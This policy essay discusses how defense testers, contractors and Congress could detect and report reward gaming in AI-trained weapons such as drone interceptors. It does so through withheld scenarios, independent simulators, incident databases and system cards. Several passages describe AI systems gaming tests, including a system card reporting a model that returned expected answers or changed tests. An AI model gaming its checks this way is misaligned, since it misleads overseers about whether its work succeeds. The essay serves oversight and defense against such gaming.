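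NHTSA's order requires companies to submit every item on the crash form, but they can ask to keep only three confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. A weapons rule could follow this model and allow much more secrecy toward the public while still requiring contractors to deliver the records to the government. Some companies would still raise their prices or decline to bid, especially those new to military work. A program office worried about losing them could start by requiring the reward definition and the logs of the final tests, which are probably the most useful records for the money.

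### Scenarios the company never sees

The department already tells testers in its manual to withhold some test data from the company, but only for software that learns from labeled examples. Extending this instruction to software that learns by trial and error would stop a company from tuning its drone, deliberately or not, to a known set of missions.

The testers would still need to measure the result independently, because new scenarios don't correct a bad scoring rule.

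CNAS proposes that the department give testers and companies the same validated simulation tools. This would save companies from building their own and let testers rerun a company's tests. But software trained in the simulator that testers use can learn to exploit that simulator's flaws. The government could share the simulator but withhold the test scenarios, then do a final check in a second simulator built by different people, where a trick that relies on an error in the first probably won't work.

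Scenarios also become less useful once a company learns why its drone failed them, because it can fix those cases without fixing the general problem. If each round needs about 150 different scenarios, as in the earlier example of a 2 percent loophole, three rounds without reuse would take about 450. Building that many would be a lot of work for a test agency, though it could use the same scenarios to test several competing drones.

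The Secretary of Defense's January 2026 AI strategy memo suggests how the department's leaders might respond. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it declared that "speed wins" and said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment." That argument has merit, because soldiers can die while they wait for a better drone.

The tests themselves needn't take long. At ten minutes each, 450 simulated missions would take 75 hours on one computer and a few hours on thirty. Resolving disagreements about the results would take longer. Reporting the results needn't delay fielding either. An interceptor that stops 60 percent of attackers may be well worth having at a base that is under attack now, provided the commander knows it stops 60 percent and not 95, and keeps other defenses in place.

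The fiscal 2026 act also created an alternative testing pathway for new military capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. A faster pathway could still require test scenarios withheld from the contractor if the test agency prepared them in advance.

### A confidential incident database

Engineers at different companies may be running into the same loopholes without knowing it. If one company's drone learns to hide targets behind its own wing, another company's engineers would want to check theirs for the same behavior. A confidential database could share the finding without naming the company, and could include cases that engineers fixed long before delivery.

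The House's fiscal 2027 text would create a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An official would collect the reports, look for trends and send out alerts. Service members, civilian employees and contractors at any level could report in good faith through a protected process. The program would also need a way to get relevant logs and information about the AI model in time to be useful. From 2027 to 2031, Congress would receive an unclassified annual report with the number of cases and the main trends, though it could have a classified annex.

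The text has weak points for this purpose. It requires "prompt" reporting but doesn't set a deadline or specify who must report. It covers AI systems "within the Department of Defense," which might exclude a prototype that a company still owns. It requires a written correction plan only for problems that need a department-wide response. If a problem affected just one program's drone, the official would coordinate whatever response seemed appropriate.

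The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026, but the Senate failed to bring its own version to the floor in a 50 to 46 vote, according to POGO (2026). As of September 18, the two chambers were about to start negotiating a final text. Both chambers' committee versions included AI incident reporting, which improves its chances of staying in the final text.

The fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires a security framework for military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* notes that the framework will address incident reporting. But the framework is about threats such as tampering and theft, not drones that game their scores without enemy interference.

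Two civilian bills show the main alternatives. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require certain AI developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would set up a voluntary program and a national database of AI failures and flaws. A voluntary database is easier to start, but the companies with the worst problems can stay out of it.

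The defense proposal could also make contractors wary. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and warns that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models if those models fall under broad reporting rules. The firm also considers the protection for people who report to be fairly weak. The government couldn't take adverse contract action against them "on the basis of that report alone," but it could presumably still cancel a contract because the report revealed that a drone didn't work.

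That protection would be hard to make complete, because the Army shouldn't have to buy an interceptor that lets 40 percent of attackers through. But the Army could give the company a fixed period to correct the problem before counting it in a competition.

Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for gaming. Suppose two companies build interceptors that game their scores. One searches its logs, finds the gaming and reports it, and the Army delays its order. The other never searches and has nothing to report. If the law punishes only companies that hide gaming they know about, the second company has the safer strategy.

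To avoid this, the government could require the search in the contract. The company would have to compare its scores with an independent measure, check a sample of logs by an agreed method, and report what it did even if it found nothing. The government would penalize the company for skipping the search or lying about it, but would not fine it for gaming that it found and reported.

Both fines in the Cruise case followed this principle, because they punished incomplete reporting rather than the crash. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for its later cooperation, which included publishing the findings of an internal investigation. Civil aviation takes a similar approach. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Crimes and accidents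 don't get that protection.

### GAO's three questions for Congress

In its June 2026 review of the operational test office, GAO raised three matters that Congress might want to address. Each affects whether an independent tester could notice gaming, though none is specifically about it.

GAO asked whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee, in some form, middle-tier programs and others outside the major-program category, such as classified ones. This would close a large gap, since roughly 95 middle-tier programs weren't on the oversight list in February 2026. Adding them would bring the list back to about its size before the 2025 cuts, when the office had at least twice as many civilian positions as it does now, so full oversight of every program isn't realistic without more people. But GAO's phrase "in some form" allows a lighter check. An action officer could read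 each program's scoring rule and ask how else a system might earn the points, which might take a day.

GAO also asked whether the office has enough authority over its own staffing, including what kind of leaders it employs, to provide the oversight that Congress expects. The office lost its senior deputy directors in the 2025 cuts, which the Secretary ordered. Every part of the department would like to set its own size, but this office's job includes telling the Secretary and Congress when a weapon doesn't work, so an ordinary budget decision can also weaken a critic. GAO reported that, as of June, the office was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. The House committee's bill has a section titled "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation," according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation.

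The third matter GAO raised was whether Congress should help the department develop its own repository for test data instead of relying on one that the Institute for Defense Analyses manages under contract. (It also asked about secure workspace for classified programs.) The halt to the institute's contract in 2025 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. But moving years of files would cost money, and the institute knows how to run the collection. The government could own the repository and still pay the institute to run it, as long as a contract dispute couldn't lock testers out.

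The House bill's "test and evaluation repository" is only a list of test sites, with no test results. Even the repository GAO has in mind would hold only what companies deliver, so it would be much more useful against gaming if contracts also required companies to deliver the logs.

### System cards

AI laboratories already disclose some of their own models' misbehavior. They usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during training.

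A good rule would require a weapons company to report something close to this. The model's developer identified the behavior, explained how it probably arose and told its customers, even though nothing had crashed and the model had passed. Laboratories began publishing these cards voluntarily, and Basumallik and colleagues note that California and New York have since enacted transparency reporting requirements for the most advanced AI.

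A card for the interceptor could be two or three pages long. It would include the reward definition, the score beside the independently measured result, any gaming the company found during training, how the company searched for it, and whether the gaming remained in the delivered version. Most of the cost would come from the search, which the company would already have done if its contract required it.

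System cards have limits as a template for weapons reporting, because the laboratory that writes the card also chooses the tests. A laboratory also has a reason to be candid, since millions of people will use its model within days and some of them will discover any cheating and post about it. Hardly anyone outside the government can test an interceptor, so a weapons company that leaves something off the card is less likely to get caught. Government testers would need the right to check the card against the logs.

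Publishing a weapon's card could also help an enemy. If the card disclosed that the interceptor turns away from attackers flying low over water, an enemy would attack that way. The details of uncorrected weaknesses should stay secret, and even a list of corrected ones might help an enemy guess which weaknesses remain.

But contractors can keep the details from the public and still share them with testers and Congress. A classified card could go to the program office, the operational test office and the defense committees, while a public version disclosed only that the company had found the system gaming a test and whether it had fixed the problem. An enemy would learn very little from the public version, and voters would at least know that the reported score had once been wrong.
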